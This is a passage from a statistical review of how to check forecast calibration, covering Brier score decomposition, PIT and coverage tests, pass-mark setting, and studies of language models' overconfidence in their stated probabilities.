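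Cumulative plots avoid grouping altogether. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues sort the cases by forecast and keep a running total of outcome minus forecast, divided by the number of cases:

C_k = (1/n) Σ (outcome_j − forecast_j), summed over the k lowest forecasts.

Calibrated forecasts produce a nearly flat line, and the slope of any stretch equals the average error there. For the hospital, the total before dividing by 500 is +4 patients after the 10% group, +4 after the 30% group, 0 after the 50% group, −6 after the 70% group and −14 at the end. It falls by eight over the last 40 patients, which gives the same 20-point error as before.

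This line gives two summary numbers, its greatest distance from zero and its range from highest to lowest point. As data accumulate, both shrink towards zero for a perfectly calibrated model, but any miscalibration eventually keeps them above zero. They are less good at detecting a large error in a small group. Measured at the ends of the groups, the hospital's line has a range of 18 patients. A calibrated model's range would average about 10 and would reach 18 at least 4% of the time, so the range is much weaker evidence against the model than the count in the 90% group. Errors that alternate in sign along the scale also largely cancel.

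Smooth calibration error is another way to handle forecasts that never repeat. It is the largest weighted average of outcome minus forecast, using only weights that change gradually with the forecast, so forecasts of 50.01% and 50.02% get nearly the same weight. In an example from Rossellini and colleagues, an event happens in 75% of cases and the forecast is always 75%, so the ECE is zero. If the forecast is lowered very slightly in every case where the event happens and raised very slightly in every other case, the ECE jumps to 37.5 points, because the two forecast values now identify the outcomes perfectly. The smooth error barely changes. It can be estimated from a finite sample without assumptions about the true frequencies, but it can miss errors that matter at a sharp threshold. Rossellini and colleagues designed their cutoff calibration error to catch those errors.

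In September 2026, Chatterjee and Barber proposed a measure based on ranks, the rankECE. It sorts the cases by forecast, multiplies each case's error by the error of its neighbour, and averages the products:

rankECE = (1/n) Σ (outcome_i − forecast_i) × (outcome_{i+1} − forecast_{i+1}).

Suppose a model gives 70% to many cases when the true frequency is 60%. A case's error is +0.3 with a probability of 60% and −0.7 with a probability of 40%, so it averages −0.1. Squaring single errors would give an average of 0.25, almost all of it due to chance. Two neighbouring cases have independent outcomes, so the product of their errors averages (−0.1)² = 0.01, which is exactly the squared miscalibration. If the model is calibrated, the products average zero, without the upward bias that comes from squaring single errors.

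Chatterjee and Barber prove that, on average, the rankECE never exceeds the true squared ECE and falls short of it by at most (V + 1)/n, where V measures how much the miscalibration rises and falls across the scale. On simulated data and on four pretrained models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, the rankECE was consistently closer to the squared ECE than binned estimates were. Estimates with n/20 bins stayed too high, and estimates with ten bins worked for two of the review models but were unreliable for the other two.

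The rankECE is still noisy after the bias is removed. If 1,000 calibrated forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it will exceed 0.0095 about 5% of the time, according to the formula Chatterjee and Barber give for their large-sample test. That corresponds to a typical error of nearly ten percentage points, so the test would usually miss a model whose probabilities are all five points too high. The cumulative total would probably reveal the error, since it would be off by about 50 events in 1,000, almost four times the standard deviation of about 13. The rankECE seems better for estimating the size of the ECE, and cumulative plots seem better for detecting a small error that runs in the same direction over much of the scale.

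### What the Brier score adds

None of these measures rewards a forecaster for being informative, since someone who always gives the base rate passes them all. A proper scoring rule judges the whole forecast. It assigns a penalty to each pair of forecast and outcome, such that forecasters can expect the lowest penalty by reporting the probability they actually believe. The Brier score, the average of (forecast − outcome)², has this property. A forecaster who believes that rain has a 70% chance, but announces q, expects a penalty of

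0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = (q − 0.7)² + 0.21,

which is lowest at q = 0.7. The absolute gap between forecast and outcome is not a proper score. Its expected value is 0.7 − 0.4q, so the same forecaster would do best to announce 100%.

For groups of cases with the same forecast, the Brier score splits exactly into three terms:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + base-rate term.

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between forecast and observed frequency. Discrimination is the average squared distance between each group's frequency and the overall frequency ȳ, so it is larger when the forecasts separate high-risk cases from low-risk ones. The third term, which statisticians usually call uncertainty, is ȳ(1 − ȳ), the score from always forecasting ȳ.

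In the hospital, 160 of the 500 patients returned, or 32%, and the split is

0.183 = 0.005 − 0.040 + 0.218.

Correcting every forecast to its observed frequency would improve the model's score by only 0.005. A forecaster who gave all 500 patients a 32% chance would be perfectly calibrated, unlike the model, but would have a worse score of 0.218.

The rain forecasts for Niamey show the same split in real data:

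| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Base-rate term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European weather centre | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| Climatology | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 |
| Weather centre, statistically corrected | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
| Statistical model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

The weather centre's raw forecasts distinguished wet days from dry ones better than climatology did, but they were so badly calibrated that always forecasting the overall frequency of wet days would have scored better. The statistical model scored 0.026 better than the corrected forecasts, and 0.001 of that difference came from calibration.

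Comparisons across datasets are even less informative, because the base-rate term changes. Someone who always predicts the base rate scores 0.25 for an event that happens half the time and about 0.01 for one that happens 1% of the time. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) lists two common misunderstandings as reading a low score as good calibration and comparing scores across different populations.

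Judging a model by its calibration error alone can be just as misleading. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, re-examined a method for correcting image classifiers that had ranked first in an earlier comparison based only on a calibration error. The method sorts each class's probabilities into bins and replaces each probability with the observed frequency in its bin. It cut the miscalibration term by more than 90%, averaged over seven classifiers on a standard set of images in 100 classes. But the Brier score rose to more than two and a half times its original value, and accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%, because the bins erased most of the differences between classes. A smoothed version of the isotonic method behind CORP reduced miscalibration much less, but kept the discrimination and had the best overall score. It seems sensible to report the terms together.

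### How well language models' confidence matches their accuracy

Neural networks tend to be overconfident, and in chatbots some of that overconfidence comes from the training that makes them usable. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open-weight models before and after that training, using the internal probabilities the models assigned to the options in multiple-choice questions. Every model became more accurate but less well calibrated. In the most extreme case, Google's small Gemma 3 model, accuracy rose from 49% to 58% while the ECE rose from 6 to 42 points.

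*ConfidenceBench*, by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), is a broad test of the confidence that models state in words. It asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them give an answer and a probability that it was correct. Some questions were about mathematics or moving objects. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts that the model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest Brier scores, both 0.103, and Gemini was right 82.7% of the time. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105 and was right 70.5% of the time.

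Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score of someone who guesses among the four options and states 25% each time. A model can score that badly and still be well calibrated. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.24. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score of 0.367, however, does show bad calibration. The base-rate term can't exceed 0.25 and discrimination only lowers the score, so at least 0.117 must be miscalibration, equivalent to a typical gap of 34 points between stated probability and accuracy.

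*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a newer model in enough detail to repeat the whole check. The researchers told ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis, each of which it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to state a probability for each. Then they had it try to solve them. They removed 13 problems that were already solved or badly posed, which left 87.

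| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0 |

The stated probabilities add up to about 54 solutions. The model found nine, which is still remarkable for open problems. The ECE is 51 points, far too large to be explained by the choice of bins or small samples. The Brier score is 0.351, and the counts in the table give approximate components of 0.27 for miscalibration, 0.01 for discrimination and 0.09 for the base rate. Some of the overconfidence may come from how the problems were selected, because a model that picks the problems it rates most solvable will also pick those it has overrated. The study can't show how the model would do on problems it rates below 50%. Some of the nine solutions also used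 closely related arguments, so they count as fewer than nine independent successes.

The probabilities still contained some information about which problems the model could solve. In a randomly chosen pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher stated probability about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. The model solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave a probability of 75% or more. A random choice of 17 problems would have included about two solved ones, while the stated probabilities implied at least twelve.

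## Checking predictive distributions for measured quantities

An analyst can check rain forecasts by grouping the days that were given the same probability. Blood pressure forecasts are harder to group because each one is a distribution, and two patients rarely get the same one. The simplest solution is to count how many outcomes fell inside their stated intervals.

Suppose a model predicts each patient's next systolic blood pressure reading as a normal distribution. For one patient, the mean is 120 mmHg and the standard deviation is 8, so the 95% interval runs from about 104 to 136. A nurse takes one reading from each of 100 patients, and 89 of the readings fall inside their intervals. If the true coverage is 95% and the patients are independent, the chance of 89 or fewer is about 1.1%. A two-sided test at the 5% level allows 2.5% at each end, so it accepts counts from 90 to 99 and rejects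 this model. It would also reject a model whose intervals contained all 100 readings, because those intervals would probably be too wide.

### Testing several levels at once

Correct coverage at one level doesn't guarantee it at another. Gneiting and colleagues compared methods for forecasting wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm in the north-western United States. Over 5,136 forecasts, the 90% intervals of a standard time-series method contained 90.4% of the outcomes, but its 50% intervals contained 55.6%. The standard deviation of the latter figure would be about 0.7 percentage points if the forecasts were independent, and about one point at most allowing for the overlap between neighbouring forecasts, so the 50% intervals were clearly too wide.

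Analysts often check a range of levels for this reason, such as 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. But if ten independent tests each have a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a perfect model, at least one will reject it about 40% of the time. Coverage tests on the same outcomes are correlated, which lowers this figure, but Valentin notes that it stays far above 5%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With ten levels, each test may wrongly reject only 0.5% of the time, or 0.25% in each tail.

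At the 95% level, the corrected test accepts any count from 88 to 100. The blood pressure model now passes with the same 89 readings, but they are no better evidence of 95% coverage than before. The corrected test allows larger gaps at each level so that ten tests together don't reject too many good models. It is therefore important to choose the levels before looking at the results. The correction also makes real errors harder to detect. If the model's true coverage is 89%, the single test detects this about 55% of the time, and the corrected test at that level only about 30%.

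### One value for each forecast

The probability integral transform (PIT) avoids having to choose levels. For a forecast distribution F and an outcome y, it is

u = F(y),

the forecast probability of a value no larger than y. If the patient with a forecast of 120 ± 8 mmHg has a reading of 128, one standard deviation above the centre, then u = 0.84.

If the forecasts are right, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For any p between 0 and 1, there is a blood pressure q such that the forecast gives probability p to a reading of at most q. Then u is at most p exactly when the reading is at most q, which happens with probability p if the reading comes from the forecast distribution. So P(u ≤ p) = p for every p between 0 and 1, which is the definition of a uniform distribution on that range. The argument works for any continuous forecast, so patients with different forecasts can go into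 the same histogram.

Departures from a flat histogram give some idea of what is wrong. The table shows what would happen if the true distribution were normal.

| Forecast | Share in lowest tenth | Share in middle two tenths | Share in highest tenth | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 20% | 10% | Flat |
| Standard deviation half the true one | 26% | 10% | 26% | U |
| Standard deviation twice the true one | 0.5% | 39% | 0.5% | Hump |
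| Centre too low by half a standard deviation | 4% | 18% | 22% | Upward slope |

Forecasts that are too narrow leave too many outcomes in their tails, which makes the histogram U-shaped. Forecasts that are too wide leave too few outcomes there, and forecasts that are too low leave too many near the top. A U shape can also appear when every distribution has the right width. If a model's forecasts are one standard deviation too high for half of the patients and one too low for the others, each end of the histogram contains about 20% of the outcomes.

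A small change makes the PIT equivalent to the coverage check. The central interval at level λ contains the outcome when u lies between (1 − λ)/2 and (1 + λ)/2. This is the same as saying that

v = |2u − 1| ≤ λ.

The folded value v is therefore the level of the narrowest central interval that contains the outcome. The reading of 128 has v = 0.68 because it lies on the edge of the 68% interval. The coverage of the 95% intervals is the share of outcomes with v no larger than 0.95, and the same holds at every other level. So plotting the cumulative share of folded values gives the coverage curve for all levels.

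The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest vertical gap between this curve and the diagonal. With N independent outcomes, a calibrated model's largest gap exceeds

√(ln(2/α) / 2N)

with a probability of at most α. At the 5% level, this limit is 0.071 for 365 forecasts and 0.136 for 100. An analyst can draw it as a band around the diagonal and reject the model if the curve leaves the band anywhere. This is a single test, so it needs no Bonferroni correction.

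Valentin recommends the band over separate tests because it accounts for how strongly coverage at one level depends on coverage at the next, but the advantage is mostly in the middle of the curve. With 365 forecasts, the band around the 50% level is slightly narrower than the Bonferroni limits for ten levels. At the 95% level, the band accepts coverage as low as 87.9%, whereas the Bonferroni test rejects even 91%. Someone who relies mainly on the 95% intervals would do better to test that level directly.

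Folding also discards the direction of the errors. If the blood pressure model's centres are always 4 mmHg too low but its standard deviation of 8 mmHg is correct, the curve of unfolded PIT values departs from the diagonal by up to 20 points. The folded curve departs by only about 6 points, which is inside the band for 365 forecasts. The unfolded test is therefore better for finding bias, while the folded test is better for finding intervals that are too narrow, especially when it is one-sided or includes a tolerance.

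### Wrong forecasts with flat histograms

In the simulation with four forecasters described earlier, all four had nearly flat PIT histograms over 10,000 outcomes. Gneiting and colleagues also report their coverage, the width of their intervals and a score:

| Forecaster | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of 90% intervals | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
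| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |
| Unfocused | 50.1% | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |

The ideal forecaster has no advantage in coverage. By chance, its coverage of 51.2% is far enough from 50% that a single test of coverage at the 50% level would reject it, while the same test would accept the unfocused forecaster.

The climatological forecaster does not use the current conditions, so its intervals are 41% wider than they need to be, but they still contain the outcome as often as stated.

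The unfocused forecaster knows the current conditions but issues an equal mixture of the correct distribution and a copy shifted by one unit, with a coin toss deciding whether the shift is up or down. After an upward shift, 17.4% of outcomes fall in the lowest tenth of the forecast distribution and 2.6% in the highest. After a downward shift, these shares swap. The two directions are equally common, so each end of the histogram gets 10% of outcomes overall, and the errors cancel in the same way everywhere else.

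The meteorologist Hamill devised a forecaster that chooses at random among three forecasts. One is half a unit too high, one is half a unit too low, and one has the right centre but a variance of 1.69 instead of 1. All three are wrong, but the PIT curve departs from the diagonal by at most 0.32 percentage points. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov band becomes that narrow only with about 180,000 forecasts.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) in the last column does put the ideal forecaster first. It extends the Brier score to measured quantities. For each threshold, it takes the squared difference between the forecast probability that the outcome is at or below the threshold and what happened (1 if it was, 0 if not), then integrates over all thresholds. Lower scores are better. Like the Brier score, it is a proper score that combines calibration with how informative the forecasts are, so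 a poor score doesn't show whether the forecasts are poorly calibrated or uninformative.

### What a flat histogram leaves open

PIT uniformity is one of the weak but easily checked conditions in the hierarchy that Resin and colleagues set out. It guarantees that intervals between any two quantiles have the right coverage on average over all the forecasts. The strongest condition is auto-calibration, which requires outcomes to match the forecast among all cases that share it. The climatological forecaster also meets this condition, but the unfocused forecaster does not. When the unfocused forecaster's distribution is centred on 2, there is an 88% chance that the coin has shifted it upwards, because true centres of 2.5 are much rarer than true centres of 1.5. The outcomes that follow such forecasts therefore average only about 1.6.

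Marginal calibration, another weak condition, requires the average of all the forecast distributions to match the overall distribution of outcomes. The unfocused forecaster fails this check because its averaged forecast distribution has a variance of 2.5, while the outcomes have a variance of 2. The climatological forecaster passes. A forecast can pass both this check and the PIT check and still fail stronger ones.

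Some conditions between these extremes turn a distribution back into yes-or-no forecasts. Threshold calibration requires the forecast probabilities of a result at or below a given value, such as 140 mmHg, to match the observed frequencies. Quantile calibration groups patients by, for example, the value that the model gives a 90% chance of not exceeding, and requires 90% of the readings in each group to be at or below it. An analyst would need a reliability diagram for every threshold or quantile to establish either condition fully, which is probably why many stop at the PIT. But if a doctor will treat patients whose pressure is above 140 mmHg, one diagram at 140 may be more useful than a flat PIT histogram.

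### Errors that cancel between groups

Suppose the blood pressure model gives a standard deviation of 6 mmHg for 500 patients and 12 mmHg for another 500. In the first group, the true errors are about 24% larger than the model's value implies, and in the second they are about 22% smaller. If all the distributions are normal, the coverage is as follows.

| Stated standard deviation | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 80% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
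|---|---|---|---|
| 6 mmHg | 41% | 70% | 89% |
| 12 mmHg | 61% | 90% | 99% |
| All patients | 51% | 80% | 94% |

The overall curve stays within about 1.5 points of the diagonal, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov band for 1,000 patients allows 4.3. The model would therefore almost certainly pass, even though it is overconfident for the patients for whom it reports the least uncertainty. Within the 6 mmHg group, the 95% intervals miss about 57 readings instead of the expected 25, a difference that any reasonable test would detect.

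The remedy is to sort cases into bins by stated uncertainty and run the coverage or PIT test in each. The bins contain different patients, so the tests are independent and a Bonferroni correction reduces their power only slightly. The smaller samples reduce it much more. With 365 forecasts in three bins, a gap of up to 14 points in each bin falls within the corrected band, and with ten bins the limit is 29. Valentin suggests three to ten bins, but a year of daily forecasts seems too little for ten.

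Binning by stated uncertainty can still miss errors. Suppose the model's stated uncertainty is 8 mmHg for every patient, but its typical error is 5 mmHg for younger patients and 10 mmHg for older ones, in equal numbers. All the patients fall into one bin, where the average squared error is 62.5. That is close to the expected 64 (8 squared), so the check passes. But the 95% intervals contain nearly all of the younger patients' readings and only 88% of the older patients'.

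Pernot (2023), in *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification*, gives the two requirements separate names. If z is the error divided by the stated standard deviation, then

consistency: average of z² = 1 at every stated uncertainty;

adaptivity: average of z² = 1 at every value of the input features.

The model that states 8 mmHg for everyone is consistent but not adaptive. Pernot argues that most validation in chemistry and materials science tests only consistency, although someone using a prediction for a particular molecule needs adaptivity.

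Pernot's example is a neural network that predicted the energy needed to break molecules into atoms. Its developers had already recalibrated its uncertainties, and the average z² over 13,885 test molecules was 0.96. Pernot sorted the molecules into 100 bins, calculated a 95% confidence interval for the average z² in each, and counted how many intervals included 1. For a calibrated model, about 95% of them should. When he sorted by stated uncertainty, 86% did, but only 60% did when he sorted by molecular mass and 62% by the fraction of atoms other than carbon and hydrogen. For many of the lighter molecules the average z² was around 0.5, so the stated uncertainties were about 1.4 times too large. Overstating uncertainty is safer than understating it, but the overall average of 0.96 did not show this error.

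There is no complete list of features to check. Pernot tried random groups instead, but these rarely revealed a local problem, and when they did, the cause was still unclear. He recommends features that are only weakly related to the errors and to the stated uncertainty, so that the check adds new information. He also recommends at least 100 cases per bin for his confidence intervals, and more than 10,000 cases in total for the share of passing bins. For a medical model, it seems sensible to start with characteristics that might affect the measurement, such as age or skin tone.

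### Global and local reliability in pulse signals

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning*, Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences in models that read photoplethysmography, the optical pulse signal that smartwatches record. They compared eight ways of estimating uncertainty, using two neural networks of different sizes. One task was to estimate surgical patients' blood pressure from ten seconds of signal. Some tests used patients who had also contributed training data, and others used only new patients.

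On the familiar patients, models with similar overall coverage could differ in how well calibrated they were at particular levels of uncertainty. After recalibration, a smaller network that predicted quantiles and an ensemble of the larger networks both had systolic intervals with coverage within 0.2 percentage points of the 95.4% target. But in bins of similar stated uncertainty, the ensemble's stated error differed from its actual error by an average of 8.4%, compared with 1.6% for the smaller network. The ensemble's predictions were more accurate, however, with an average error of 8.6 mmHg against 10.5, so it isn't obvious which model a clinic should prefer.

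On new patients, an ensemble of the larger networks without recalibration had almost exactly the right coverage, 68% and 96% against targets of 68% and 95%. But its average error was 12.3 mmHg, compared with 14.9 mmHg for always predicting the median of the training data. Like the climatological forecaster, the ensemble was well calibrated but gave doctors little information about the individual patient.

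Recalibration could worsen coverage for new patients. Conformal prediction adjusts intervals until they have the right coverage on a separate set of cases. For the larger network, it raised the systolic coverage of the 68% intervals from 65.5% to 68.3% on familiar patients but lowered it from 64.9% to 58.9% on new ones. It slightly improved the 95% intervals for new patients. The method's guarantee holds only if the cases used for the adjustment are interchangeable with the test cases. Bench and colleagues suspect that the two sets of patients were too different, and they draw no firm conclusions about which method works best on new patients.

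The number of patients also matters. The adjustment used 16,200 recordings from only 45 people, and the test set had 57,600 from 144. If all the test recordings were independent, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov band would be 0.6 points on either side of the diagonal, but with one recording per patient it would be 11 points. The right width is somewhere in between, so small differences in coverage on new patients may be due to chance.

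Some of this study's evidence for poor local reliability is weaker than it looks, because errors scatter widely even when the stated uncertainties are exactly right. Bench and colleagues plotted each prediction's error against its stated uncertainty and judged local reliability to be poor because the errors were widely scattered. If the errors are normal and the stated standard deviation is exactly right, 38% of errors are less than half the standard deviation and about 5% are more than twice it.

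The results for the other task, detecting atrial fibrillation, raise a similar problem. One recalibrated classifier had an expected calibration error of 4.8 points overall, but 22.9 points on recordings without atrial fibrillation and 33.8 on recordings with it. The study treats this as a failure of adaptivity, but even a perfectly calibrated classifier can show such gaps. Suppose it correctly gives 100 recordings a 60% chance of atrial fibrillation, and 60 of them have it. The classifier is right about all of those 60 and wrong about the other 40, with 60% confidence each time, so its confidence doesn't match its accuracy in either group. Sorting by the true answer breaks the rule that whoever picks the groups must not know the outcomes. Grouping recordings by patient age or device type would be a fair test.

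The same recalibration reduced the overall calibration error, but it also lowered the classifier's accuracy on recordings with atrial fibrillation from 54% to 36%, while raising it on the others from 86% to 95%. That could be a serious loss for a device meant to find atrial fibrillation.

### Sets, ellipses and particle clouds

For counts, such as the number of patients who return to hospital, the cumulative forecast probability rises in jumps, so the PIT isn't uniform even for a perfect forecast. The usual solution is to pick a random point within the jump at the observed count. If a model gives a 30% chance that no patients return, and none do, the PIT value is a random number between 0 and 0.3.

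Weather services often issue an ensemble, a small set of simulated outcomes, and check where the real outcome ranks among them. With ten simulations there are eleven possible ranks, all equally likely if the ensemble is perfect. Nine of those ranks lie between the lowest and highest simulations, so even a perfect ensemble's range contains the real outcome only 82% of the time. Outcomes outside the range therefore aren't necessarily a sign of overconfidence.

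If a model produces only intervals or sets, an analyst can still count how many outcomes they contain. In *Calibration Assessment for Nested Uncertainty Sets*, LeDuc (2026) checks several levels together by counting the outcomes that fall inside the smallest set, between each set and the next, and outside the largest, which accounts for the correlation between levels. LeDuc then calculates a Bayes factor, which compares the probability of these counts if the model is miscalibrated with their probability if it is calibrated.

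If the true coverage is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, every count of readings inside the 95% intervals, from 0 to 100, has a probability of 1/101, or 0.99%. Under a calibrated model, the probability of the observed count, 89, is 0.72%. The ratio of these probabilities, the Bayes factor, is 1.4, which is hardly any evidence of miscalibration, although the ordinary 5% test rejected the model. The Bayes factor depends on what one assumes about the alternatives to calibration, and LeDuc advises reporting that assumption.

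LeDuc tried the method on a program that tracked a weight on a spring using a slightly wrong model of the spring, and counted a Bayes factor above 10 as a detection. With a moderate error in the model, the test detected miscalibration 9% of the time from 20 cases, 64% from 200 and 98% from 2,000, so a pass on 20 cases is weak evidence of calibration. When the model was correct, the test raised a false alarm in only one of 1,000 trials with 20 cases, and in none with the larger samples.

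For several quantities at once, such as systolic and diastolic pressure, a multivariate Gaussian forecast has ellipses instead of intervals. The squared distance of the outcome y from the centre μ, measured relative to the stated covariance Σ, is

D² = (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ).

If the forecast is right, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are quantities. For two uncorrelated quantities that each miss by one standard deviation, D² = 2, so the outcome lies on the edge of the 63% ellipse. That 63% can be used like a folded PIT value, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test works as before. But because the distance combines all directions, a forecast that is too narrow for systolic pressure and too wide for diastolic can still pass.

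A robot may represent its position by a particle cloud, which is a set of weighted guesses. Valentin projects the particles and the true position onto a randomly chosen direction, such as north-east, and checks whether the true position falls inside the central interval of the projected particles. The choice of directions must not depend on the outcomes. A cloud can be too narrow in only one direction, so the check needs enough directions to detect this, and Valentin suggests five to twenty per dimension. A robot's successive positions are strongly related, so the ordinary coverage test isn't valid and a sequential test is more suitable.

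## Setting a pass mark: overconfidence, tolerance and sample size

A calibration score can't show whether a model is good enough until someone sets a value to compare it with. The hospital model's ECE was 4.4 points, and chance alone would have produced about three. Pernot (2024), in *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values*, notes that researchers mostly use calibration statistics to compare methods, almost never validate calibration itself, and leave readers to judge the result. The best of several methods may still be poorly calibrated. Pernot examined nine published sets of predictions of chemical and physical properties, all with uncertainties their developers had already calibrated. Only four passed a test of whether the average z² (the squared ratio of error to stated standard deviation) was 1.

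That statistic has a known target, but others don't. One example is the rank correlation between the size of the errors and the stated uncertainties. It should be positive, but even a perfect model won't reach 1, because some errors are small by luck when the uncertainty is large. An analyst can estimate the right value by simulation. The analyst keeps the model's stated uncertainties and replaces each real error with

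simulated error = stated uncertainty × random number,

where the random numbers have mean 0 and variance 1. These errors are calibrated by construction. The average of the statistic over many such simulations is the reference value. Two of the nine datasets, both about a class of crystals called perovskites, had a correlation of 0.40. The reference was 0.42 for one of them and 0.50 for the other, so the same score was about right in the first case and clearly too low in the second.

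This method's weakness is that someone must choose the shape of the random numbers' distribution. The scaled errors were not close to normal in eight of the nine datasets, although most people would choose a normal distribution. In one dataset, the reference value for a binned calibration error was 0.056 with normal errors and 0.082 with a distribution that produces more extreme values. In another, the model failed a consistency check with normal errors but passed with the more extreme distribution. Pernot recommends trying at least two shapes and not using the statistic for validation if the reference values differ by more than their statistical uncertainty.

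Yes-or-no forecasts avoid this problem, because a probability of 70% fully determines how the outcome varies. In *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Sumler, Devlin and colleagues (2025) used resampling to set an ECE limit for each classifier they tested. A classifier that predicted people's incomes failed with an ECE of 2.5 points against a limit of 1.1. Another, which predicted which customers would leave a telephone company, passed with 3.5 points against a limit of 6.7. The income classifier's limit is lower because its dataset is much larger, so chance alone produces smaller errors.

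### Rejecting only overconfidence

The tests of coverage described so far reject intervals that are too wide as well as intervals that are too narrow. For safety, the second error is usually worse, because a planner who trusts a narrow interval takes risks without knowing it. Valentin therefore rejects a model only if too few outcomes fall inside its intervals. For N forecasts with intervals at level λ, the rule is

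reject if the number of outcomes inside < the α-quantile of Binomial(N, λ),

where α is the accepted chance of rejecting a model whose coverage is exactly λ. With 100 blood pressure readings, 95% intervals and α = 5%, the model passes with any count from 91 to 100. The two-sided test accepted 90 to 99, so the new rule is slightly stricter about narrow intervals and never rejects wide ones.

The same change works for the folded PIT test of the whole coverage curve. The model passes if, at every level,

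observed coverage ≥ λ − √(ln(1/α) / 2N).

For 365 forecasts the permitted shortfall is 6.4 percentage points, compared with 7.1 for the two-sided band.

For yes-or-no events, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, define a similar measure, the conservative calibration error:

CCE = the largest value, over all stated probabilities p, of p − P(event | stated probability = p).

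Their monitors estimate the probability that the assumptions behind a safety proof still hold for a robot or vehicle. A monitor that overestimates this probability may miss a real danger, while one that underestimates it only raises false alarms, so the CCE counts only overestimates. It therefore has to be calculated for the safe event, which in the hospital example is staying at home. The hospital model gave a 90% chance of returning to a group of patients of whom 70% returned, so its CCE for returning is 20 points, but overestimating that risk is the cautious error. Its CCE for staying at home is only two points, which comes from the group given a 90% chance of staying at home, of whom 88% did. Chance tends to inflate these figures too, especially if some groups are small.

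Sumler and colleagues propose a score that penalises overconfidence more than caution, the average of

(p − outcome) × log(p / (1 − p)).

The new score and the ECE gave opposite results for two models. The customer model passed on ECE but failed on the new score, apparently because its highest probabilities were too high. The income model, after a standard correction, failed on ECE but passed on the new score. However, the new score penalises confidence in the wrong answer, so it can miss a model that underestimates a danger. The logarithm is zero at p = 50%, so a monitor that gives every pump a 50% chance of being faulty gets a perfect score even if 90% of them are faulty.

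### Tolerating harmless errors

No real model is perfectly calibrated, and a large enough sample will reveal even a trivial error. Suppose a model's errors are normal but 1% larger than its stated standard deviations imply. Its 95% intervals would contain 94.8% of outcomes, a shortfall that hardly matters. A two-sided test of the average z² would still reject the model about half the time with 19,000 cases, and almost always with 100,000. Lane (2025) notes in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that rejection is inevitable with enough data, because real data never match a theoretical distribution exactly.

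Valentin's second change is to state in advance how large an error is acceptable. With a tolerance ε, the one-sided rule for the curve becomes

observed coverage ≥ λ − ε − √(ln(1/α) / 2N).

As N grows, the last term shrinks towards zero but the tolerance stays, so a model whose coverage is at most ε too low no longer fails just because the sample is large. Typical tolerances are between one and five percentage points. The same tolerance is much more generous at high levels. Lowering coverage from 50% to 48% barely changes the number of misses, but lowering it from 99% to 97% triples it. Anyone who relies on the 99% intervals should probably set the tolerance in terms of misses.

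Valentin tried the tests on a year of weather forecasts. A regression on the previous 30 days predicted each day's maximum temperature at one weather station in 2016, as a normal distribution with an average standard deviation of 3.2 °C. The two-sided test of the unfolded PIT values rejected the 365 forecasts at p = 0.001. The one-sided test of the folded values, with a 2% tolerance, passed them. Other combinations gave these verdicts:

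| Test on the same 365 forecasts | No tolerance | 2% tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Unfolded PIT | Reject | Reject |
| Coverage at 18 levels, with Bonferroni correction | Reject | Pass |
| Folded PIT, one-sided | Pass | Pass |

An engineer who ran all of these and then picked one could get either answer.

Valentin considers both main verdicts legitimate. A forecasting scientist would retrain the model, while a safety engineer could cite the pass as evidence that it is fit for use. The safety engineer's conclusion seems too strong. With 365 forecasts, the one-sided test with tolerance permits a shortfall of 8.4 points, so a model whose 95% intervals contained only 87% of outcomes would pass. The observed coverage was below the stated level, and the 18 separate tests rejected the model's coverage at several high levels. Valentin describes those rejections as the large-sample problem, but 365 is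 not a large sample. With the Bonferroni correction, a rejection at the 95% level would require more than 30 misses when 18 are expected, and a safety engineer might not consider that many extra misses harmless.

The reason for the two-sided rejection is also unclear. Valentin attributes it to a small bias in the forecast mean, but the average forecast matched the average temperature to within a tenth of a degree. A constant error of that size would shift the PIT curve by about one point, while a p-value of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about ten points. The errors may have been skewed, or the bias may have changed direction with the weather.

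### How much bias the folded test ignores

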